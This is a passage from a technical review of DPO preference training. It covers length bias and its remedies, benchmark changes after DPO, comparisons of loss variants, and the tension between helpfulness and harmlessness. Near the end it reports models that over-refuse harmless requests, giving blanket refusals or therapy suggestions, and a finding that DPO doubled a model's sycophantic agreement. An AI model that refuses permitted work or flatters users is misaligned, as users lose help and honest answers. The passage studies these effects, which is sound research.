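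The length penalty enters the margin as a bonus for longer chosen answers because it accounts for part of the preference in advance, which leaves less for the model to learn from those pairs. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer. Before training, both log-ratios are 0, but the length term makes the margin 1, so the modelled preference is 0.73 and the pair's gradient weight is 0.27 instead of 0.50. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the margin is −1 and the weight rises to 0.73. Somebody preferred that answer even though it was shorter, so it probably has other merits.

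Models trained with the penalty still wrote slightly longer answers than the SFT model, but far from twice as long. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the dataset's chosen answers on 256 prompts. The penalty raised the win rate a little on conversations and lowered it a little on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. If most of DPO's wins had come from length, cutting so much of it should have lowered the win rates more than this, especially since GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher.

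A developer can keep DPO's answers short by setting beta as high as 0.5, or by combining a small beta with the length penalty. Park and colleagues found models of both types whose answers had the same average length. The penalised models had moved further from the reference model, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on conversations and close to 15% higher on summaries. In GPT-4's judgment, the extra movement had improved the answers in some way other than making them longer on average.

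With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a 90% margin of error of about five percentage points, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, though their exact size is uncertain. It is also unclear whether the model improved in accuracy, layout, tone, or its sense of which questions deserve a long answer. These results come from one small model and one judge.

### Labellers who prefer long answers

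The usual explanation for the growth in length is biased data, in which chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones. Curci and colleagues note that drawing answers from many different models does not remove this bias if the better models also write more.

The bias toward longer answers can be much larger than in Park and colleagues' data. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used MultiPref, a public dataset with about 31,000 judgments by 227 people. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, people preferred it about 73% of the time. DPO on these judgments lengthened a small model's answers from 289 tokens to 385, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 310 to 378.

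But the data can't fully explain the longer answers. Park and colleagues' models doubled the length of their answers after training on data in which the preferred answers were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones. In MultiPref, annotators favoured Markdown formatting almost exactly as strongly as they favoured length, yet DPO hardly changed how often the models used Markdown. Either length is unusually easy for a model to change, or something in DPO amplifies differences in length.

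Park and colleagues attributed the problem to the model extrapolating badly. They treated the log-ratio as a score and checked how it varied with length. Length had little or no relationship with the score on answers from the dataset, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the score on answers the trained models had written.

Those percentages describe the model's own implicit scores, which don't involve a judge's verdicts, so they don't measure the share of DPO's gain that comes from length. Some of the relationship between length and implicit score is also inevitable. When it writes an answer, a trained model tends to pick tokens that it favours more than the reference model does, so each further token adds to the log-ratio on average.

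### A loss that adds up tokens

The other explanation is that small differences add up over a long answer, because the DPO loss uses the log-ratio of the whole answer, which is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

Suppose training has made every token in both answers about 2% more likely, a log-ratio of 0.02 per token, without teaching the model anything about which answer is better. A 300-token answer then has a log-ratio of 6, and a 100-token answer has a log-ratio of 2. With beta at 0.1, if the long answer is the chosen one, the margin is 0.1 × (6 − 2), or 0.4, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51. If the short answer is chosen, the margin is −0.4 and the loss rises to 0.91.

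Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO overrates long chosen answers and neglects good short ones. Each update also acts on more tokens when the answer is long.

This argument is incomplete because DPO can also make the tokens of both answers less likely. In that case, every sign in the example flips and the short chosen answer benefits. Adding up tokens makes length matter, but it does not by itself determine whether answers get longer or shorter.

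Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024; not the RM-Bench team) give a different derivation in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each answer and find that the less probable answer gets the larger derivative. The longer answer is nearly always less probable, because each token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. DPO therefore mainly changes the probability of the longer answer, raising it if that answer was chosen and lowering it if it was rejected.

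This is weak as a proof, because the loss depends on log-probabilities, and its derivatives with respect to those are equal and opposite for the two answers, whatever their lengths. A simpler part of their argument is more persuasive. Making a long rejected answer less likely does not have to make short answers more likely, since the model can move to other answers, including other long ones. Pairs with long chosen answers would then lengthen the output more than pairs with long rejected answers shorten it.

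### Changing the sum: SamPO and LD-DPO

Lu and colleagues' remedy, SamPO, counts the same number of tokens from each answer. If one answer has 300 tokens and the other has 100, SamPO adds up only 100 of the 300, chosen at random. In the example above, both sums come to 2 and the misleading margin disappears.

To show that the original DPO loss has a problem, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The chosen answer was always the longer one in the first subset and always the shorter one in the second. They trained the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B on each subset and averaged its scores on five tests with known answers. The starting model averaged 49.7. Training with DPO on the first subset raised the average to 51.0. Training with DPO on the second lowered it to 40.6, and the score on an instruction-following test fell from 37 to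 6. Training with SamPO on the second subset gave an average of 49.7.

SamPO prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the sum caused it, but the model still gained nothing from those pairs. Pairs in which the shorter answer won may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as the kind of question, so comparing the two subsets does not perfectly isolate the effect of length.

On the full dataset, DPO lengthened Tülu 2's answers from 262 to 372 tokens. SamPO lengthened them to 339 and had a higher length-controlled win rate, 17.6% against DPO's 15.0%. Both differences were larger for Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic conversations. DPO's answers there averaged 250 tokens and beat the SFT model's 74% of the time, while SamPO's averaged 113 tokens and beat them 83% of the time. On Reddit, however, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54.

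Lu and colleagues also had 30 annotators mark the answers of a 72-billion-parameter model as acceptable or incorrect. The share of acceptable answers was 70% after SFT, 72% after DPO and 78% after SamPO. On logic and mathematics questions, it was 73% after DPO and 84% after SamPO. The scale was coarse, but annotators did not have to compare long answers with short ones.

Liu and colleagues' method, LD-DPO, gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends past the length of the shorter one. If the answers are 100 and 300 tokens long, a discount factor of 0.5 halves the weight of the longer answer's last 200 tokens. A factor of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a factor of 0 removes the extra tokens from the calculation.

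Liu and colleagues tested LD-DPO on six models, three that they had taken through SFT themselves and three finished chat models. On AlpacaEval, ordinary DPO lengthened the answers of all six, by 8% to 41%. LD-DPO's answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's (Liu and colleagues round this to 10–40%) and slightly shorter than the starting model's in all six cases. LD-DPO also had a higher length-controlled win rate than both DPO and the starting model. For Llama 3 8B after SFT, answers averaged 167 tokens and the win rate was 8.4%. With DPO, the figures were 235 tokens and 12.6%, and with LD-DPO they were 144 tokens and 16.8%.

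So preference training can improve judged quality while making answers shorter, which shows that the improvement doesn't require extra length. The size of LD-DPO's advantage over its rivals is less certain, because Liu and colleagues tried a range of discount factors and report the best, while Park and colleagues' penalty had one fixed setting. The best factor for the finished Llama 3 chat model was 0.5. Lower factors hardly shortened the answers further and made them worse, so some of what DPO learns from the ends of long answers is useful.

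### Dividing by length

SimPO, a popular relative of DPO, removes the sum in a simpler way. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and score an answer by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target: the chosen answer has to beat the rejected one by at least that much.

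When SimPO's loss did not divide each answer's log-probability by its length, the length-controlled win rate on a Mistral 7B model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. This shows that a loss with no reference model needs the division. DPO's log-ratio already partly corrects for length, because the reference model also gives long answers low probabilities. Meng and colleagues found that the correlation between answer length and the trained model's average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO.

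A loss that is less sensitive to length does not always produce shorter answers. In three of Meng and colleagues' four setups, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's, by up to 26% on AlpacaEval. But when Lu and colleagues trained Pythia with SimPO on the Anthropic conversations, answers shrank to an average of 15 tokens. In one case, the model answered only "Sure!" where the preferred answer offered to send some links.

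*Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) also complicates the loss explanation. Its method, which adds a third, "gold" answer to the training data, sums token log-probabilities without dividing by answer length, yet the models it trains do not become verbose.

### Length in 2025 and 2026

Length bias is still a problem, although developers now routinely guard against it. Curci and colleagues (October 2026) used a length-normalised version of DPO, which keeps the reference model but divides each log-ratio by the length of its answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch to avoid length bias in the reinforcement learning that follows DPO.

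Ferrara and colleagues tested the older remedies on MultiPref. SamPO produced longer answers than ordinary DPO at both model sizes. Park and colleagues' penalty removed 77% to 89% of the added length but overcorrected, so the model tended to favour the shorter answer when the two differed greatly in length. Ferrara and colleagues' own method, which resembles that penalty but learns its strength from the labels during training, removed about half of the added length.

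With a stronger penalty, at the setting Park's team had published, the small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, but its use of Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe this kind of side effect as a general hazard. When they added a length penalty to reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter model, its answers became shorter as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They did not run this experiment with DPO. They also reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases, and none came with enough evidence to show that it removed the bias without shifting it elsewhere.

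### What share of the gain is length?

The easiest estimate compares DPO's gain on AlpacaEval before and after length control.

| Starting model | Raw win rate, before → after DPO | Length-controlled, before → after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | 6.2 → 12.5 (+6.3) | 8.4 → 15.1 (+6.7) | Meng and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 4.6 → 15.5 (+10.9) | 6.2 → 18.2 (+12.0) | Meng and colleagues |
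| Mistral 7B, finished chat model | 14.7 → 24.9 (+10.2) | 17.1 → 26.8 (+9.7) | Meng and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B, finished chat model | 25.3 → 37.9 (+12.6) | 26.0 → 40.3 (+14.3) | Meng and colleagues |
| Tülu 2 13B, after SFT | 5.1 → 10.7 (+5.6) | 10.0 → 15.0 (+5.0) | Lu and colleagues |

On these figures, length accounts for at most about a tenth of the gain, even for Tülu 2, whose answers grew by 42%. DPO made the finished Llama 3 model's answers slightly shorter, so added length can't have contributed to its gain.

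In other runs, little of the gain remains after correcting for length. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B with DPO after SFT, its answers grew by 21% but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.14 points. They give no raw win rate, so their figures don't show how much of any gain came from length, but length would explain most of any substantial raw gain. Park and colleagues' run on the Anthropic conversations, where the win rate stopped rising once the answers had doubled in length, may be similar.

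For the better-documented chat models of 2024, length explains a small part of the judged gain, and the rest could be anything from accuracy to tone. The share varies partly because DPO lengthens answers by very different amounts. Lu's and Liu's teams both trained the finished Llama 3 8B chat model on UltraFeedback, and one found no change in length while the other found a 21% increase. The share also varies because judges differ in how they respond to length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When one answer was shorter because it had been cut off, all five usually chose the longer one.

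More data would not settle this either, because Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference labels cannot separate a real benefit of length from a bias towards length that all labellers share. The formula predicts exactly the same verdicts if longer answers are assumed to be better and every labeller correspondingly less biased towards them. Any estimate of how much of the gain is "only" length therefore depends on a judgement about how much a longer answer is worth.

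## Test scores before and after DPO

If DPO improves only style, scores on tests with known answers should stay roughly where SFT left them. (Style can still have a small effect, because a grading script may miss a correct answer in an unfamiliar layout.)

### Three versions of Llama 3 8B

Feuer and colleagues made this comparison on SOS-Bench, a collection of about 152,000 questions that they assembled from existing tests. They report separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The world knowledge score also covers mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, although more than half of its questions come from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The instruction-following score is based on only 740 prompts. The safety score combines tests of refusals, toxic language and social bias, and nearly half of its questions come from a single bias test.

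The table gives scores for three versions of Llama 3 8B before and after DPO on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Each version had first been through SFT on a different dataset. The 95% margins of error are about 0.5 points for world knowledge, 3.5 for instruction following and 0.3 for safety. Only the Arena-Hard score, in the last column, comes from a model judge.

| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
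|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | 25.5 → 24.5 (−1.0) | 43.8 → 44.5 (+0.7) | 50.6 → 51.0 (+0.4) | 4.3 → 12.4 (+8.1) |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 (−1.8) | 36.6 → 38.5 (+1.9) | 43.9 → 48.9 (+5.0) | 18.0 → 40.8 (+22.8) |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 (−1.8) | 41.4 → 39.4 (−2.0) | 47.9 → 48.5 (+0.6) | 9.2 → 13.8 (+4.6) |

After DPO, the Magpie model's judged score more than doubled, but it got about 400 more of the 22,550 world-knowledge questions wrong. World-knowledge scores fell by more than the margin of error in all three runs. The changes in instruction-following scores were all small enough to be due to chance. Only the Magpie model became clearly safer.

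The UltraChat row is less reliable than the others because an appendix table in the same paper has different figures. That table gives 46.8 for safety after DPO, which would turn the small rise into a fall of 1.1. It also gives 4.36 for Arena-Hard before DPO, which would double the gain on that benchmark.

These results fit the style view well, but the gain of 22.8 and the loss of 1.8 are on different scales. If DPO makes nearly every answer a little clearer, a judge may prefer most of them, whereas a knowledge score changes only when an answer goes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The model may also have lost one or two points because it got worse at picking an option and stating it in the expected form, rather than because it forgot anything.

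Feuer and colleagues note that they used only one preference dataset, and they expect that a much larger one could change the result. They also note that they tested only models with 8 billion parameters, and that earlier work on RLHF had found such losses only in small models.

### Tests on which scores rise

A similar recipe gave more encouraging results on another model. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) took Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat, trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback and tested it on 13 benchmarks. On the 12 that don't use GPT-4 as a judge (all but MT-Bench), DPO raised eight scores, lowered three and left one unchanged. Accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, rose from 26.8% to 30.6%, and the score on a test of whether statements about sport are plausible rose from 61.8% to 72.3%. The score on MMLU, an exam covering many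 subjects, fell from 60.9% to 59.9%, which is consistent with the loss of world knowledge in Feuer's runs.

Saeidi and colleagues conclude that DPO and related methods do little to improve reasoning. For DPO, that conclusion rests partly on an error. They give its average on seven reasoning tests as 65.64, just below the SFT model's 66.09, but the seven scores they list average 68.29. (The figure 65.64 is DPO's average on two question-answering tests in another table.) The corrected average is 2.2 points above the SFT model's, and the sports test alone accounts for 1.5 of those points. They report one run per method, and the gain on GSM8K is about 50 problems out of 1,319, not far above what chance could produce.

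In another experiment, they skipped SFT and ran DPO directly on the pretrained model. It scored 36.0% on GSM8K and 63.1% on MMLU, higher than the model trained with both SFT and DPO, although it was worse at conversation. SFT on UltraChat may therefore have lowered these scores, in which case some of DPO's gain over the SFT model was recovery of that loss.

They also report a large effect on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Mistral's own finished chat model scored 68.2 after DPO, against 49.5 for a copy given extra SFT on UltraChat instead. The gap may therefore come as much from the extra SFT lowering one score as from DPO raising the other.

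### The DPO stage in open training reports

Larger open projects use more varied preference data than UltraFeedback and tune the DPO stage more carefully. *Tulu 3* (2024) came with separate checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so anyone can measure the effect of the DPO stage alone, at much larger sizes than in Feuer's study.

The *Olmo 3* report includes a useful control, which asks whether a model gains from the contrast between two answers or just from seeing more good answers. The Olmo team took the SFT version of their reasoning model and continued SFT on the chosen answers from the DPO dataset. This lowered the score on every test. DPO on the same data, with the rejected answers included, raised the model's performance. The gain must therefore depend on the contrast, since imitating the chosen answers did harm. (The rejected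 answers in this kind of data come from a much weaker model.)

The Olmo team then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from both the SFT and the DPO checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. Starting from the DPO checkpoint gave the best overall result. On some tests that reinforcement learning targets directly, such as the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the model without DPO nearly caught up. For those skills, the gains from DPO seem to be ones that reinforcement learning would have produced later anyway.

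An average over such tests can also miss a change in behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked how often Olmo 3 7B sides with the user out of deference. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. This unwelcome change in what the model does came from a training recipe that improved its benchmark scores.

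Small changes to the loss can also determine whether the model still works after training. *GroupDPO* (2026) tests methods that learn from several answers to a prompt at once. One experiment starts from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct and trains it on groups of eight answers. With a loss based only on contrasts between answers, the model averaged 38.2% on six mathematics tests after 200 steps and 0.0% at the end of training. Adding a term that, like SFT, rewards the model for keeping good answers likely raised the final average to 46.5% with the same beta, and to as much as 50.4% with a larger one. Although this method is only related to DPO, the result shows that a before-and-after comparison can depend heavily on when training stops.

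### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

Most benchmarks give a model one attempt at each question, so a higher score can have two causes. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may now solve more reliably the problems it used to solve only sometimes. Giving the model several attempts at each question distinguishes between these causes.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. In four independent attempts, it has a 94% chance of getting at least one right ($1 - 0.5^4$) but only a 6% chance of getting all four right ($0.5^4$). If training raises its success rate to 90%, those chances rise to nearly 100% and 66%. The model could already solve the problem before training, but a user who asks once now has a 90% chance of getting a correct answer instead of 50%.

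In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both figures at each stage. They trained three Qwen models to solve problems using Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The model translates the problem into formal statements, runs Z3, repairs its mistakes and then answers. For SFT, Ganguly and colleagues kept a teacher model's attempts that reached the right answer through sound formal work. For DPO, they paired such attempts with failed ones, or with ones that reached the right answer on weak formal support. They therefore based the labels on correctness and the quality of the formal work, not on a judge's taste.

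They tested each model four times on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Stage | Average accuracy | At least one of four right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Before training | 85.6 | 97.0 | 64.1 |
| 4B | SFT | 96.0 | 99.5 | 89.2 |
| 4B | SFT + DPO | 97.0 | 99.8 | 91.7 |
| 9B | Before training | 94.8 | 99.4 | 85.8 |
| 9B | SFT | 97.2 | 99.7 | 92.3 |
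| 9B | SFT + DPO | 97.7 | 99.8 | 93.4 |
| 27B | Before training | 99.1 | 99.8 | 97.7 |
| 27B | SFT | 98.9 | 99.9 | 97.1 |
| 27B | SFT + DPO | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

The 4-billion-parameter model could solve almost the same problems after DPO as after SFT. Both versions solved 7,213 problems at least once, while only the DPO version solved another 25 and only the SFT version another 8. DPO raised the share of problems with four right answers by 2.5 points, much less than the 25 points SFT had already added.

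The first figure had almost no room to rise, partly because many of the questions are multiple-choice and four guesses will often include the right option. A smaller test on 1,000 harder problems is more informative, because the model failed to solve more than a quarter of them before DPO. DPO raised the share solved at least once only from 71.5% to 71.8%, but it raised the share solved every time from 40.9% to 43.9%, so the model mainly became more consistent.

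DPO changed the models' behaviour without giving them a new ability, as one would expect if it only reweights answers that the SFT model could already give. The gain did not come from writing more, since the 4-billion-parameter model used 7% fewer tokens per attempt after DPO and the largest model used 14% fewer. The share of problems with a correct answer that Z3 also verified rose by four to five percentage points.

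But on the harder problems, consistency improved just as much when Ganguly and colleagues replaced the DPO stage with more SFT, using the same amount of computation. The resulting model solved 44.0% of the problems every time, level with the DPO model. It was slightly behind on average accuracy (59.1% against 60.3%) and on problems solved at least once (70.0% against 71.8%), but with 1,000 problems these gaps could easily be due to chance.

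That seems to contradict the Olmo result, where more SFT on the chosen answers did harm. The difference is probably due to the quality of the examples. Ganguly and colleagues had filtered theirs for correct answers and sound formal work, so imitating them helped. If the chosen answers are no better than what the model already writes, copying them teaches it little, but it can still learn from how they differ from worse answers.

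### When DPO and SFT teach the same thing

SFT and DPO gave nearly the same accuracy in a study of a very small model. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The best SFT model was right 89.87% of the time. Adding DPO raised this to 90.05%, and DPO without SFT reached 89.46%. Each figure comes from a single run. Changing beta between 0.1 and 0.5 made hardly any difference.

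The mathematics of the task explains why. The model gives one score to the correct label, $z_c$, and another to the wrong label, $z_r$. With only two labels, the SFT loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_c}+e^{z_r}} = -\log\sigma(z_c - z_r)$$

Feng and Yang use the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected answer. The DPO loss they give leaves out the reference model, so it becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta(z_c - z_r))$, where $z_c$ and $z_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. When $\beta = 1$, this is exactly the SFT loss. Other values of $\beta$ still push the same two scores apart and change only how much weight each example gets, so a second stage of training with this loss could hardly have added much.

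They also trained the model to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen answers and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones. DPO raised the overlap with the original text by at most 0.28 points on a score of about 42, no more than the usual variation between random seeds. The model was small and DPO used only 65 to 325 preference pairs, so this result is weak evidence about DPO in a chat assistant.

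### A test of the superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known experiments on whether post-training teaches more than style used SFT, not DPO. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy kept rising with more examples, roughly following a power law, whereas under LIMA's hypothesis a small number should be enough.

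To see what was improving, they collected the wrong answers of Llama 3 models on two of these tasks and used GPT-4o to classify the mistakes. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 training examples. Reasoning mistakes kept declining as the training data grew to the full sets of 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,700 multi-step questions. So the models learned the style quickly, as the hypothesis holds, but needed more examples to learn the task.

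Raghavendra and colleagues then compared two Llama 3 8B models, one trained on 1,000 of LIMA's general conversations and the other on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K model's in 0.24%. It used the judging instructions from the LIMA paper, which were not written for marking mathematics. The result shows that win rates and accuracy can differ widely, but the reversal is not general. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o chose the more accurate model's answers more often, by 57% to 20%.

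Higher accuracy after more SFT doesn't show where the ability came from. A pretrained model might already solve many of these problems occasionally and learn from the examples to solve them reliably, as the Qwen models did. Raghavendra and colleagues treat the continuing fall in reasoning mistakes as evidence against the hypothesis. It does count against the claim that a few examples are enough, but testing the stronger claim, that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's abilities, would require repeated attempts at each problem.

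None of this applies directly to DPO, but it suggests that LIMA's account is too simple even for the training stage it describes.

### Beta and the path of training

The choice of beta can also affect these scores. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, varied beta in 13 steps from 0.0005 to 0.1 on three pretrained 7-billion-parameter models, with no SFT stage first. Each run was short, at 200 training steps, and updated only a small set of added weights.

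Pollanen measured abilities with 14 short probes. For each one, he compared the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, corrected for length, with a positive margin meaning that the right answer scored higher. Mistral 7B's average margin on the three logic probes was positive only at beta values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and was slightly negative at 0.009. The sign could flip near these values with other random seeds, so the margin seems to fluctuate around zero rather than reveal a narrow ideal setting. Llama 2 7B's logic margin was negative throughout, and Qwen 1.5 7B's changed smoothly.

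DPO optimises the gap between chosen and rejected answers. On Llama 2, runs with a larger gap had worse logic margins, with a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 runs. The run that had learned the preferences best was one of the worst at logic. Mahadik's team similarly found that the lowest DPO loss never came with the best test results.

Pollanen also tested whether training at one beta affects the results of later training at another. One set of Mistral 7B runs trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic margin was +0.29 for the first set and −0.12 for the second (p = 0.03). He compares this to metal that stays deformed after the load is removed. A simpler explanation is that the second set trained for twice as long, and longer training may lower the margin at any beta. Runs of 400 steps at 0.01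 would distinguish between the two explanations.

(Pollanen calls a larger beta "more alignment pressure", while most researchers describe it as a tighter hold on the reference model. The wording doesn't affect the measurements, but it makes his conclusions easy to misread.)

Three logic probes are far too few to measure reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K was highest at a beta of 0.02, where the logic margin was −0.02, and Pollanen takes this as a sign that a benchmark can hide damage to reasoning. With a margin so close to zero, it is just as plausible that the probes missed something GSM8K measures. The experiment does support running several seeds and several values of beta before attributing a gain or loss of a few points to DPO.

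### Whether the choice of DPO variant matters

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to DPO, usually with evidence that the new method wins more comparisons. On tests with known answers, the differences are smaller and less consistent. Feuer and colleagues applied several methods to their UltraChat model. The table shows results for four of them, taken from the appendix that disagrees in places with the paper's main results.

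| Method | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. ORPO drops the reference model and adds the SFT loss. IPO trains towards a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever-wider one. All four methods at least doubled the judged score, but the two with the highest judged scores had the lowest scores for world knowledge. ORPO didn't reduce world knowledge, but its safety score fell by nearly five points. Every method scored below SFT on at least one measure.

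Saeidi and colleagues also found that KTO scored higher than DPO on GSM8K, at 34.7% against 30.6%, with IPO at 31.3%. On MMLU, all the methods they applied after SFT scored between 59.1% and 59.9%, slightly below SFT alone. They used the same beta and learning rate for every method, so KTO may have led partly because those settings suited it.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuning each separately with at least six betas and four learning rates. With a model of 3 billion parameters, all eight reached a length-controlled win rate between 10.3% and 11.4% on AlpacaEval, up from 5.0% after SFT. With 8 billion parameters, the four losses that compare the chosen answer with the rejected one, including DPO, scored between 26.8% and 28.3%, while the four that raise or lower the probability of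 each answer separately scored between 20.8% and 23.2%.

Part of the similarity follows from the formulas. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two log-ratios. When beta is very small, $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is close to one half for every pair, so the loss simply pushes chosen answers up and rejected ones down with equal force. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that several other losses push in the same direction as DPO in this limit. The methods differ in when they stop pushing. A loss that treats answers separately eases off once the chosen answer has become likely enough, even if the rejected one is still ahead of it.

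Gorbatovski's results come from model judges, so they don't show whether careful tuning would also close the gaps on GSM8K or prevent the loss of world knowledge. They do give reason to doubt a new method's lead of two or three points if its inventors tuned it more carefully than they tuned DPO. The choice of training data can matter at least as much. In Feuer's runs, the same DPO data raised the judged score by 22.8 points after SFT on Magpie but by 8.1 after SFT on Tulu-SFT-Mix. That difference of 14.7 points is larger than any between the methods in the table.

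## Helpfulness and harmlessness

Tests with known answers only cover requests that the model should answer. When a request is harmful, the model may need to refuse, and refusing instead of helping is a change in behaviour, however the refusal is worded. DPO can greatly change how often a model refuses. But a higher refusal rate does not show whether the model has learned to recognise harmful requests or just refuses more requests of every kind.

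### Two goals that pull against each other

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) described the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a year before DPO existed. They collected the conversations that Park's team later used to study length. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and compared two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which was treated as the rejected one in training.

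Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. If the two kinds of data were unrelated, the models would have scored about 50%. Their lower scores mean that the features of the winning answer in one dataset tend to appear in the losing answer in the other.

Training on a mixture worked better, especially for larger models, but many early assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. Some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. The model could learn from the harmlessness pairs what to avoid, but not how to reply well to a harmful request. "I can't answer that" probably earned a high score and was easy to learn. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues also proposed having crowdworkers pick the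 best reply in future, so that a model could learn to explain why a request is harmful and talk the user out of it.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on the same data. The models trained only on harmlessness chose correctly on 98.67% of pairs where refusing was right, but on only 5.76% of pairs where answering was right. They had learned to prefer refusals, but almost nothing about which requests to refuse. DPO fits its log-ratios to the same Bradley-Terry formula, so training on only harmlessness pairs would give a model the same incentive to prefer refusals.

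One remedy is to collect two labels for each pair of answers. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked each pair once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When the question was how to become a serial killer, they ranked the more complete and better organised answer as more helpful and the refusal as less harmful. A single label would have recorded only one of these judgments. Safe RLHF trains a separate model on each ranking, then uses reinforcement learning to make answers more helpful while limiting harm.

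SafeDPO brings safety labels into DPO without the extra models. It first goes through the preference pairs. If people chose an unsafe answer over a safe one, it swaps the two, and if both answers are unsafe, it drops the pair. Helpfulness can then decide only between two safe answers. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(m - \Delta\,(h_r - h_c)\big)$$

where $m$ is the usual DPO margin, $h_c$ and $h_r$ are 1 if the chosen or rejected answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and $\Delta$ is a positive constant. When the rejected answer is unsafe, the margin has to be larger by $\Delta$ to reach the same loss. With $\Delta$ at 1, such a pair starts training with a modelled preference of 0.27 instead of 0.50, and its gradient weight is 0.73.

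### Measuring refusals in both directions

A fair test should measure at least three things: how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal), and how useful it is on ordinary tasks. Usefulness needs its own measure because a model can become vague or inaccurate without refusing anything. A single combined safety score, like the one Feuer and colleagues report, can hide trade-offs among the three.

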